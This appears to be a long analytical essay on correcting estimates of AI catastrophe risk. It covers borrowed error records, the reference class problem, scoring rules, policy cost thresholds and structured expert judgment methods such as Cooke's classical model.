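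How the regulator estimates the true rate matters even more. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque's estimate that allows for steadily improving safety would lower the company's bound to 0.19%. In their preferred model, which gives recent years more weight, the estimated risk rose from 4.4 to 195 per 100,000 reactor-years after Fukushima. A regulator using this model in 2010 would have corrected the bound to 0.27%, a comfortable pass, but that one accident would have raised the corrected bound to 10.5% a year later, a clear failure.

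The regulator must also choose whether to correct for the miss by shifting the company's range or by widening it. The 1975 study gave an upper bound six times its central estimate, but the observed rate was 14 times the central estimate. To include that rate, the study's range would have had to extend about 1.5 times as far on a logarithmic scale. Widening the company's range by the same factor gives an upper bound of 0.50%, compared with 4.0% for a shift. Both corrections are fitted to a single miss, which is a poor guide to how wide a 95% range should be or how far to shift it.

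The Space Shuttle's two losses in 135 flights imply a bound of 0.45% if the regulator applies the error in the engineers' estimate and 82% if it applies the error in the managers'. Benjamin and colleagues' guideline for new systems gives less extreme bounds of 0.60% if the designers used familiar technology and put safety first, and 1.5% if they developed new technology under significant time pressure. The verdict on the company would then depend on how it built the system, which the regulator could investigate.

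### The corrected bounds compared

The table uses the main reading of each record. The direction of error shows whether forecasters' estimates were too low or too high. For AI results, "too low" means that forecasters underestimated progress, so raising the risk estimate also requires assuming that faster progress is more dangerous.

| What people estimated | Cases | Direction of error | Correction | Corrected upper bound (illustration) |
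|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities in nuclear and particle physics | 340 pairs of measurements | Both ways | Widen, k = 1.9 | 0.84% |
| National populations in 1985 | 114 countries | Assumed both ways | Widen, k = 4.1 | 8.6% |
| US energy in 1990 | About 180 quantities in each of three editions, before exclusions | Both ways | Widen, k = 4.6 | 13% |
| AI results in the XPT, superforecasters | 4 | Too low | Shift, m = 9.3 | 2.7% |
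| AI results in the XPT, experts | 4 | Too low | Shift, m = 3.1 | 0.91% |
| OpenAI's risk levels in 2025 | 3 | About right on average | Shift, m = 0.9 | 0.28% |
| Nuclear proliferation over 25 years | 42 questions | Too high | Shift, m = 0.62 | 0.19% |
| Border changes over 25 years | 40 questions | Slightly too low | Shift, m = 1.2 | 0.36% |
| Threats to American democracy | 69 events | Too high | Shift, m = 0.34 | 0.10% |
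| Reactor core melts, 1975 study | 10 melts in 14,500 reactor-years | Too low | Shift, m = 14 | 4.0% |
| Shuttle losses, engineers | 2 losses in 135 flights | Too low | Shift, m = 1.5 | 0.45% |
| Shuttle losses, managers | The same 135 flights | Far too low | Shift, m = 1,500 | 82% |

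## Can any reference class fit a risk that has never occurred?

The company's corrected bound could be anywhere from 0.10% to 82%, depending on which record the regulator uses. The regulator can't settle this by finding the one correct record, because even an ordinary event, such as one man's death, belongs to many classes with different frequencies. Philosophers have known this since the nineteenth century, and the problem is much harder for an AI catastrophe, which has never occurred.

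### One man, many death rates

The logician John Venn described the difficulty of choosing a reference class in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Every person has countless properties and therefore belongs to countless classes. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis will die this year. The insurer can look up the death rate for 50-year-old Englishmen or for people with tuberculosis, but the man belongs to both groups and their rates differ.

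Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who named this the problem of the reference class, advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This works when one class lies inside another, but often they only overlap. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, discuss a rodeo where only 10 of the 1,000 spectators paid, which gives a 99% chance that a spectator called Alfred didn't pay. But Alfred is a former Boy Scout, and 9 of the 10 scouts present paid, which lowers the chance to 10%. Alfred is also Canadian, and 2 of the 3 Canadians paid, which makes it 33%. Alfred is the only Canadian scout present, so there are no statistics for the narrower class that combines the two.

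Reichenbach thought the only remedy in such a case was to learn more about people who belong to both groups. In this example the totals happen to be enough, but real problems seldom contain such a clue. Nine scouts and two Canadians would make eleven payers if no one were both, but only ten people paid, so at least one payer must be both, and that can only be Alfred.

*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that this problem affects the main rival theories of probability as well as the view that a probability is simply a frequency within a class. Someone who defines probability as the share of equally possible cases has to choose the set of cases, and someone who defines it as a physical tendency has to choose which features of the situation matter. People who treat probability as personal belief can avoid the problem by allowing any consistent set of beliefs,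 but then the resulting number gives nobody a reason to act on it.

Hájek's partial solution is to treat every probability as conditional. The man has one chance of dying given his age and another given his illness, and he need not have an unconditional chance of dying as well. The company's bound is 0.84% given that its analysts err like physicists and 8.6% given that they err like demographers. Both figures can be correct, but the regulator still has to decide which one to act on, and Hájek concedes that this part of the problem remains.

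Roth and Tolbert show that the reference class problem shrinks when people make many predictions. Suppose two statistical models give different forecasts for the same 1,000 hospital patients, one predicting that 10% will return within 12 weeks and the other 30%. The patients themselves form a reference class, so counting how many return will show that at least one model is wrong. Its designers can correct it and repeat the comparison until the two models' forecasts rarely differ by much. The median superforecaster and the median AI expert in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) disagreed by a factor of eight about extinction, but nobody can test their forecasts this way because there is only one humanity.

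### Is AI extinction further out than other events?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a uniquely correct reference class, but they regard the problem as a matter of degree. Estimates of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on the data an insurer uses, which is good enough for selling insurance. Geopolitical events are harder to classify, and AI extinction is much harder still. The main uncertainties are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people will lose control of it, and they think we can learn nothing about either from past events.

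An unprecedented risk can still be estimated credibly if a good theory connects it to smaller events. No asteroid has destroyed civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help to show how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers estimate when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but even if this were right, it wouldn't give the chance of losing control.

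Philip Tetlock, who ran the geopolitical forecasting studies, thinks apparently unique events usually belong to some broader class. In 2015 no country had left the euro, but forecasters could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency, all of which have happened many times.

Tetlock's tournaments are evidence for this view. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Good Judgment Project trained its volunteers to consider several reference classes before looking at the details of a case. Its combined forecasts on more than 500 events were on the right side of 50% about 86% of the time. Many of those events, such as the fall of a particular government, had never happened before in quite that form.

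However, the tournament organisers chose questions that experts thought had between a 10% and a 90% chance of a "yes". Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, acknowledge this and say there are sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of their methods to fall towards zero as events become rarer. They add that nobody knows how rare an event has to be before the methods stop helping. The tournaments therefore show that forecasters can cope with novelty, but provide little evidence about how well they do when events are also improbable.

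### Attempts to count anyway

Some researchers have built reference classes for AI risk despite these objections. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects several. The starting probabilities for extinction by 2070, which range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, come from these classes. The table gives the figures for a 50-year period. The averages depend partly on weights that Freitas-Groff chose by judgment.

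| Class | What the figure measures | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Share of other species driven extinct | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0 | 59% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that one kills everybody | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
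| Other alleged threats to humanity, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |

The average for newly dominant species is more than a thousand times the average for other alleged threats, so someone who thinks of AI as a rival species will be far more worried than someone who thinks of it as another alleged threat. There are reasonable arguments for both views. Much of the case for AI risk concerns what intelligent beings do to less intelligent ones, which favours the species comparison. But humans may differ from the animals they drove extinct, and AI may differ from humans, in ways that weaken that comparison.

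The figures for inventions show how much can depend on the way an analyst divides up history. No invention has caused human extinction, so a plain frequency would be zero. Freitas-Groff avoids this with a standard starting assumption that amounts to adding half an extinction and half a non-extinction to the count. After n harmless inventions, the estimated chance for the next one is

0.5 / (n + 1)

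Grouping past inventions into seven broad kinds gives an extinction risk of about 6%, while counting the same history as 81 separate inventions gives 0.6%. Both figures would roughly double under another common starting assumption, which adds one hypothetical extinction and one non-extinction to the record.

Freitas-Groff describes the exercise as rough and encourages readers to adjust the results using other arguments. The exercise also produced much higher figures, from 5% to 60% depending on the class, for the share of humanity's present resources that AI would come to control. These figures include cases in which people are content with the arrangement, so they aren't estimates of catastrophe.

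Jacob Steinhardt, who ran the 2021 contest on AI benchmarks, counted catastrophes instead. Since 1500, 11 events, all of them epidemics, wars or famines, have each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, or about one every 50 years. Catastrophes that kill 10% are about a tenth as common, which implies a 5% chance of one in the next 25 years. Steinhardt then added 10 percentage points for AI, so two-thirds of the 15% total came from a judgment about AI rather than from the historical class.

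Steinhardt based that judgment partly on studying the same events. The worst catastrophes tended to involve something that could spread or coordinate on a large scale, such as a pathogen or an army, and AI systems can copy themselves, adapt and work together. A reference class can therefore help identify dangerous features even if it can't supply a probability. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that past catastrophes can offer qualitative lessons.

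Counts like this depend on the threshold. A looser definition of catastrophe gives 51 events since 1500 instead of 11. De Scheemaekere, Oosterlinck and Szafarz, in *Issues in Identifying Economic Crises*, warn that threshold-based definitions risk being arbitrary and that economists tend to leave out averted crises. A count of deaths also leaves out the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which may be more informative about the risk of catastrophe than some of the famines it includes.

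Steinhardt's pattern, in which ten times the deaths means a tenth of the frequency, does not extend reliably to extinction. It would give a 0.02% chance of extinction a year, or about 1.5% by 2100. But humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, and a species facing that risk every year would almost certainly have died out long ago. Even catastrophes that kill 0.1% of humanity are less than half as common as the pattern implies. Asteroid researchers can extrapolate from small impacts to large ones because physics connects them, but nothing similar connects a famine with the end of humanity.

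### Reference class tennis

Estimating from a class of past cases is often called taking the "outside view", while reasoning from the details of the case at hand is called taking the "inside view". In some experiments the outside view is clearly more accurate. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, which is when they said they had usually finished earlier essays. Their usual finishing time would have been a better forecast than their plans.

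Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argues in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* that people have stretched this result much too far. With homework, the past cases resemble one another, the new case resembles them just as closely, and the same causes are probably at work each time. None of this holds for AI that improves itself. Yudkowsky gives three classes for it:

- Beliefs that a new world is coming. One commenter put their historical success rate at zero, which suggests that nothing much will happen.
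- Jumps in the rate of growth, such as the arrival of farming and industry. The economist Robin Hanson used these to predict an economy that doubles every week or two.
- Deep changes in how complex things come about, such as the origin of life. Yudkowsky's own choice suggests that any forecast based on ordinary history will be far too cautious.

Whatever happens with AI, someone can say afterwards that it obviously belonged to the reference class that fits the outcome. Yudkowsky calls arguing back and forth over which class applies "reference class tennis" and prefers weak, vague predictions based on causes.

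Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the discussion with one projection and had spent much time on Yudkowsky's other arguments. He thought that both sides rely on abstractions, which should be judged mainly by how well they have worked before. "Farming" and "industry" summarise events that historians know a lot about, he argued, whereas "self-improving" intelligence has no such record. Yudkowsky proposed dropping the labels, listing the underlying facts and seeing how much they still imply. By that test, the invention of agriculture seems to tell us little about AI.

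Freitas-Groff finds the tennis objection informative but not decisive, because some classes are more plausible than others, and collecting them at least shows which ones a person must accept to reach a high or low estimate. This is a fair defence of collecting classes, but it doesn't help anyone choose between them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI forecaster, once recommended the outside view but later urged people to stop using the term. He had heard it applied to extending trends, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and dismissing ideas that sound like science fiction. He estimated that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The experiments support estimates from closely similar cases, but people were using the same term to lend credibility to the other methods. Some readers objected that they still found the broad distinction between inside and outside views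 useful. That may be so, but anyone who corrects an AI risk estimate "on the outside view" should say which past cases they used.

In reply to Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky proposed as a rule of thumb that if a new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another, the argument is an analogy and doesn't deserve the authority of a reference class. AI extinction fails this test for most of the event classes above; for example, it is less like an epidemic or a famine than those are like each other.

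### Can a track record replace a class?

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject past accuracy as a reason to trust a forecaster who can't point to similar events. Their example of an election forecaster who predicts an alien landing shows that skill in one subject need not carry over to another. They add that the usual forecasting scores barely change when someone exaggerates small risks.

Two scoring rules are common. The Brier score squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

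Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who judge separate sets of events. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and both forecasters know them exactly. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports anything below 1% as 1%, even a one-in-a-million risk. They estimate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, and a trillion under the Brier rule, to be 95% sure that F gets the better score.

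G's floor matters only for the 1% of events with a true probability below 1%, and even there it costs little. Averaged over all events, G loses about 0.000025 points per forecast under the logarithmic rule and 0.00000033 under the Brier rule. Luck moves the score on a single forecast by about 0.3. Since luck averages out with the square root of the number of forecasts, the numbers needed are roughly

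(0.3 / 0.000025)² ≈ 140 million

(0.3 / 0.00000033)² ≈ 800 billion

The arithmetic is right, but the numbers are so large mainly because F and G forecast different events, so each one's luck has to average out separately. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck would cancel. About 100,000 forecasts would then be enough under either rule, and only the roughly 1,000 on which F and G disagreed would affect the comparison.

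An analyst can catch a gross exaggeration more easily by looking only at the small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true probability is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, the chance of seeing none would be only about 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that such exaggeration is "empirically undetectable" is therefore too strong, though it does hold for an overall score that mixes rare events with common ones.

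This doesn't solve the problem with the track records of people who estimate AI risk. Nobody has 300 settled questions about disasters comparable to extinction, and using 300 questions about unlikely election results would raise the alien problem again. In the XPT, short-run accuracy was also almost unrelated to views on catastrophe. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* suggests that tournaments could instead forecast short-run events that may lead to a catastrophe, but that this will help only if those events are in fact precursors and point to something people can do.

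Scoring may also encourage high estimates. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty. A forecaster who thinks the true probability is equally likely to be one in a million or 1% gets the best score, on average, by reporting about 0.5%. That is also the right probability to bet at, but a reader who sees only "0.5%" can't tell that nearly all of it comes from the 1% possibility.

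Narayanan and Kapoor have other reasons to suspect that AI risk estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and people who already worry about extinction may be more inclined to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor leave out reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI. An analyst correcting an estimate can't follow that rule, though it may be reasonable in a political debate, because the correction has to allow for errors in both directions.

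### A new event and an old habit

Another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that although the catastrophe would be new, people have been making overconfident estimates for a long time. An analyst could therefore study people's past overconfidence instead of the event itself. The whole practice of borrowing error records depends on this reply.

Hanson made an early version of this argument in a mailing-list exchange with Yudkowsky, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005). Yudkowsky had said that no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI to support an outside view. Hanson proposed collecting all the cases where somebody predicted an event and said nothing else was like it, then checking how often the event happened. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had a good idea of the answer before choosing the class, and asked why he shouldn't instead use predictions about technology, or predictions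 by people whose names end in N. Hanson conceded that choosing data with the result in mind can introduce bias, but thought the inside view was so often bad that even a crude comparison would usually improve on it.

Yudkowsky's homework example suggests choosing a reference class by whether the same causes still apply, rather than by whether the class feels natural. A student's past essays predict how long the next one will take because whatever delayed the student before will probably do so again. Similarly, an error record should match new estimates in the causes of error, not only in the kind of people making the estimates.

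Two cases support this stricter requirement. Superforecasters were well calibrated on short-range geopolitics, but in the XPT they gave too little probability to progress on AI benchmarks. These were the same type of forecaster, with similar training and habits, but the source of error was different. The US Energy Information Administration's past errors, by contrast, were a useful guide to the size of its later ones. The agency was still using similar methods to forecast the same quantities, so the causes of error had probably not changed much.

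Some causes of past error, such as the hidden systematic errors in physics, plausibly have counterparts in AI risk estimates, but others don't. For example, some errors in the energy projections came from assuming that current laws would continue. An unconditional estimate of AI risk doesn't make that assumption, so an analyst who applies the whole widening factor from the energy projections is adjusting partly for a source of error that the estimate doesn't have.

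The best case for studying an estimator's habits is a single person's history. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that Yudkowsky has made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions about technology and its dangers at each stage of his career, without obviously learning from them. It weighs this against two reasons to trust him: he has thought about AI risk for longer than almost anyone, and he developed many of the original arguments. Although the same person made all these predictions, on similar subjects, a handful of them can't establish a correction factor, and his later estimate may rest on better reasoning than the earlier ones. Checking that requires comparing the arguments, which means taking the inside view.

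By Yudkowsky's rule of thumb, a new case fits a reference class if it is about as similar to the members as they are to each other. An AI risk estimate doesn't fit a record of physics measurements alone, because it is far less like a measurement of a particle's mass than two such measurements are like each other. It fits better in a broad record that mixes particles, populations, energy and politics, because those cases already differ widely. But those subjects also need very different corrections, so broadening the record makes it easier to argue that AI risk belongs in it but makes the record less useful for deciding how large the correction should be.

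### If nothing fits

Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should make policy without relying on a probability estimate for the risk. They think a state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, such as a probability nobody can justify. They recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also want governments to respond faster to new evidence, and still consider forecasts of AI milestones useful.

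Avoiding numbers can also be dangerous. In 1961 the US military's joint chiefs thought a planned invasion of Cuba had about a 30% chance of success, but they told President Kennedy it had "a fair chance". Mellers and colleagues report that whoever wrote the phrase meant "not too good" and that Kennedy allegedly took it as more encouraging. The invasion, at the Bay of Pigs, failed. But numbers can mislead too. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%, which astonished people who considered 15% enormous.

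One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay made a different objection, that the risk estimate doesn't show what a policy would achieve. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids if nobody tried to deflect them, then work out how much a deflection programme would help. AI has no such baseline. Companies work on making their systems controllable because customers want that, so nobody can say what the risk would be "without safety work".

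Others still give numbers but report a wide spread. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* uses a chain of six steps from a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. The first is whether anyone can build a suitably capable AI, and the last is whether an AI that had taken over would destroy or severely limit humanity's potential. Reviewers of the report gave a probability for each step, and their median answers imply a 9% risk of catastrophe. The model fits a curve to the reviewers' disagreement, on which about a tenth of experts put the risk above 17% and a twentieth above 27%. Its designers doubt that any single average of such opinions would be credible. But the curve doesn't measure how wrong the reviewers might all be, and it leaves out those who rejected the six steps altogether.

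Decision-makers also tend to reduce a wide range to a single number. Freitas-Groff's lowest and highest figures, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, have an ordinary average of 8.3%, but their geometric mean, which averages them on a logarithmic scale, is 0.4%. A government could therefore honestly cite the same range to justify treating AI as either an emergency or a moderate concern.

The remaining option is a rule that appears to need no probability. Nassim Taleb, a writer on extreme risks, and his co-authors argue that society should take precautions without waiting for a reliable estimate when harm can multiply and spread through a whole system. Tetlock and colleagues describe this as accepting many false alarms to miss very few real threats, and they give a hypothetical example based roughly on tournament results. A superforecaster who aims to catch half of the real threats will also sound the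 alarm for 16% of the harmless cases. Catching 99% of the threats raises that false alarm rate to 90% for a superforecaster and 96% for ordinary forecasters.

Taleb's group doesn't want precautions against every frightening story, and compares some risk claims to frivolous lawsuits. Tetlock and colleagues reply that nobody can dismiss the frivolous claims without judging how improbable they are. Without that judgment, anyone with a worst-case story could veto genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. They also ask whether a prudent president would have acted differently in the autumn of 2019 if the estimated chance of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%. If so, probability estimates matter even for risks that are hard to estimate.

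A simple cost comparison shows when it matters. Suppose a policy costs C and removes a fraction f of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost L. It is worth adopting if the probability of the catastrophe, p, satisfies

p > C / (f × L)

Narayanan and Kapoor's preferred policies have other benefits that cover their cost, so C is zero or less and the policies are worth adopting at any value of p. Every other precaution is worth adopting only if p is above some threshold, whether or not its supporters state one. But they only need to know whether p is above the threshold. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and a policy would remove a tenth of the risk. If the policy costs $1 billion, the threshold is 0.01%. Both the median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% and the median AI expert's 3% are well above that, so the government can adopt the policy without deciding who is right. If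 the policy costs $100 billion, the threshold is 1%, which lies between the two estimates, and the government has to decide which one to trust.

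## How can a record be chosen or combined defensibly?

Leaving an AI risk estimate uncorrected because no record fits it exactly is equivalent to choosing a widening factor of 1. An analyst who does correct the estimate needs reasons that would persuade someone who dislikes the result. One way to find them is to write down tests that a record can fail, and to decide what counts as failing before calculating any correction.

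### Six tests

1. The past estimates take the same form as the new one. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* distinguishes probabilities from values of a measurable quantity, such as a future oil price.
2. The past forecasts looked at least half as far ahead. The tournament that produced the first superforecasters fails this test for any date after 2028, because its questions generally closed within a year, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*.
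3. The estimators got about as much feedback. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19* notes that overconfidence depends on how often people learn the results of their predictions, and that weather forecasters seem particularly well calibrated.
4. At least half of the large misses had causes that could also affect the new estimate.
5. The record holds at least 100 independent cases. A 95% range should miss about one time in 20, so in a record of 20 cases the size of a single miss would largely determine the correction.
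6. Nobody chose or dropped cases because of how they turned out.

The cut-offs of a half and a hundred are judgment calls, but without cut-offs any record could pass the tests. The table applies the tests to an estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100.

| Record | Form | Horizon | Feedback | Causes | Cases | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical measurements (Bailey) | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
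| Population and energy projections (Shlyakhter) | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| AI milestones | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Geopolitical tournaments | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Geopolitical forecasts over 25 years | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Rare accidents | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Some of these verdicts are debatable, especially in the column for causes. AI milestones still do worst, which is surprising because they are the only record on the same subject as the estimate. They fail on causes because they concern what AI can do, not whether people can control it. They fail on cases because most of the misses come from two or three surprises, and on selection because people scored many of the forecasts as soon as AI reached the milestone.

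Counting how many criteria each record passes would be misleading, because an analyst can fix some failures but not others. An analyst could restore the countries Shlyakhter excluded from the population record, but couldn't add another 90 independent core melts to the reactor record. Whether a record passes also depends on the estimate being calibrated. For a forecast of cybercrime losses in 2031, the energy projections pass on both form and horizon. An analyst who breaks an AI risk into steps could therefore use different records for different steps.

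### Four procedures, one example

Several imperfect records remain after the tests, and an analyst can use them in at least four ways. Suppose the records come from five fields. The stated ranges were the right width in the first field but should have been 1.4, 2, 2.8 and 4 times as wide in the others. Once the analyst has corrected the widths, the errors within each field follow a bell curve. The analyst then receives a new estimate from a sixth field, which has no record.

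| Procedure | Reach of the new 95% range on each side, in stated standard errors |
|---|---|
| No correction | 2.0 |
| Most similar record | 2.0 to 7.8, depending on the record |
| Largest correction | 7.8 |
| Average of the records | 3.9 |
| Hierarchical model, spread between fields treated as known | 5.6 |
| Hierarchical model, spread estimated from the five fields | 7.2 |

Shlyakhter advises using the record from the most similar field. This assumes that people can agree on which field is most similar, and that estimates in the new field have exactly the same degree of error as estimates in that field. Neither assumption is likely to hold for AI risk. Two reasonable analysts could choose different fields and get ranges that differ by a factor of four.

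Taking the largest correction assumes that too wide a range does little harm. That may be acceptable for some purposes. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, suggest that enforcing a risk threshold may require conservative assumptions and upper bounds, but that rougher estimates may be enough to decide which precautions to take first. However, the largest correction can only grow as the analyst adds records. If every record measures the same true factor with some random error, the largest of five results will on average be too high by 1.2 standard deviations of that error, and the largest of 20 by 1.9. The procedure therefore tends to select the noisiest record, and a regulator who kept adding records would eventually get a correction large enough to prevent any approval.

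Averaging assumes that the analyst knows how much weight each record deserves. Jackson and colleagues describe how weather forecasters weight several models by their past accuracy and get well-calibrated combined forecasts. But nobody can weight error records by how well they have corrected past estimates of AI catastrophe. The example gives all five records equal weight on a logarithmic scale, which produces a factor of 2.

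Averaging the factors makes the range too narrow, even with the right weights. The averaged range extends 3.9 stated standard errors on each side. It would almost never miss the true value in a field where the true factor is 1, but would miss it a third of the time where the factor is 4. The average miss rate over the five fields is 11%, more than twice the 5% expected of a 95% range.

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes the same mistake in combining experts' estimates. If one expert gives a 90% range of 0 to 1 and another gives 10 to 11, averaging the endpoints produces a range of 5 to 6, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging the two probability distributions instead produces a range of about 0 to 11.

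A hierarchical model does something similar for fields. It assumes that each field has its own factor, k, and that these factors come from a common distribution:

log k = m + τg

error = k × z

Here m is the logarithm of the typical factor, τ (tau) measures how much fields differ, and g and z are independent draws from a standard bell curve. The error is in units of the stated standard error. In the example, the typical factor is 2 and τ is about 0.55, so roughly two-thirds of fields should have factors between 1.2 and 3.5. The sixth field could be well calibrated or badly overconfident, and allowing for both extends the range from 3.9 to 5.6 stated standard errors. Shlyakhter's model of overconfidence works the same way within a single field.

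The calculation of 5.6 leaves out the uncertainty in τ, which is large with only five fields. If the fields are independent, the 95% interval for τ runs from 0.33 to 1.58. With the typical factor held at 2, the range for the sixth field could then extend to anywhere from 4.5 to 22 stated standard errors. Averaging over the uncertainty in both m and τ gives the 7.2 in the table. With 20 fields and the same observed spread, the range would extend to between about 4.9 and 7.5, so finding more fields would help far more than adding cases to the existing ones.

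The model also assumes that the sixth field comes from the same distribution as the other five. This is doubtful for AI catastrophe, because fields get an error record only if somebody can eventually check the answers. If people are more overconfident where nobody can check, even a hundred scored fields would give too small a correction. The hierarchical model is still the easiest of the four to defend for a field without a record, because it doesn't require anyone to judge which of the other fields the new one resembles. Reporting the 7.2 without the range of 4.5 to 22 would be misleading.

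### Making a record on purpose

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a different approach, called the classical model, in the 1980s. The analyst creates an error record for the experts making the new estimate, instead of borrowing an existing one.

1. Experts answer the questions of interest along with about ten calibration questions from their own field. They don't know the answers to the calibration questions, but the analyst does or soon will. For each question they give a middle value and a 90% range.
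2. The analyst measures each expert's statistical accuracy, which is roughly the probability of doing so badly by chance if the expert's stated probabilities were right. For example, if an expert's 90% ranges miss seven of ten true values, the chance of at least that many misses is about 1 in 110,000.
3. The analyst multiplies this score by a measure of informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. The product sets the expert's weight in the combined answer, and experts whose accuracy falls below a cut-off get no weight.

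In an elicitation on food-borne illness for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts answered a calibration question about how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. The experts' medians averaged 533, but combining their full distributions gave a median close to 200, whether or not the experts were weighted by performance.

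Cooke and colleagues reviewed 49 studies from after 2006, with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three-quarters of the experts did so badly that a standard test would reject their stated probabilities at the 5% level. To compare weighting experts by performance with weighting them equally, they calculated the performance weights from 80% of the calibration questions in each study and scored the combined answers on the rest. Performance weights did better in 42 of the 49 studies, which would happen by chance about once in five million tries.

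However, the combined score that performance weights won on rewards narrow ranges as well as accurate ones. On accuracy alone, performance weights did slightly worse, averaging 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) found the same pattern across 33 of these studies. Performance weights won on the combined score in 26, and their answers were about twice as informative but less statistically accurate. Anyone mainly worried that ranges are too narrow should hesitate before replacing equal weights.

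Much of the improvement in central estimates also came from asking experts for ranges, not just middle values. The usual method of averaging the middle values produced errors 1.46 times as large as combining the experts' distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with performance weights.

Earlier tests were less favourable. Colson and Cooke report that the first, by Robert Clemen, found performance weights ahead in 9 of 14 studies, which is not statistically significant. Two later tests by other researchers gave conflicting results. Colson and Cooke argue that all three used a method biased against performance weights, since leaving out one question at a time penalises the experts who did well on it. The objection is reasonable, but the strongest evidence for the classical model still comes from reviews that its inventor co-wrote.

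The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 of the questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0% to 100% across the sets. Cooke and colleagues conclude that such tests support the method in general, not any particular set of weights.

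But experts differ in ways that luck can't explain. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers at random among the members of each panel, 1,000 times per study. The real panel's average accuracy exceeded that of 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 studies, whereas we would expect this in only two or three if differences between experts were just noise. An expert's calibration on some questions therefore helps predict their calibration on similar ones.

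### Have AI risk panels used calibration questions?

Recent panels on AI and cybercrime mostly have not tested their experts on questions with known answers. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked security experts how likely a criminal group would be to create working malware with help from AI systems of varying ability. Seven experts answered all the questions, and the researchers excluded two for misunderstanding them. The two discussion groups disagreed sharply. One thought that solving hard hacking puzzles showed that an AI system could help real criminals, and the other thought it showed very little. The workshop had no questions with known answers, so its results don't indicate which group to believe.

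*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a larger study from the same research programme, used nine experts. They differed greatly in how confident they were about their own uncertainty, and calibration questions could help to judge such differences. But the study's method, set out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), gives every expert equal weight. It leaves checks against real outcomes for later. One planned check is to publish predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps attackers.

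*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) tested AI stand-ins for experts on questions with known answers. Language models played five specialists and predicted how often a particular AI agent would succeed on a cybersecurity benchmark, given the results of other agents. The two most advanced models were typically wrong by only 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points. However, the ranges that the models gave as plausible contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as calibrated. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the agent outperformed every agent the panel had seen, which is a small-scale version of an unprecedented event.

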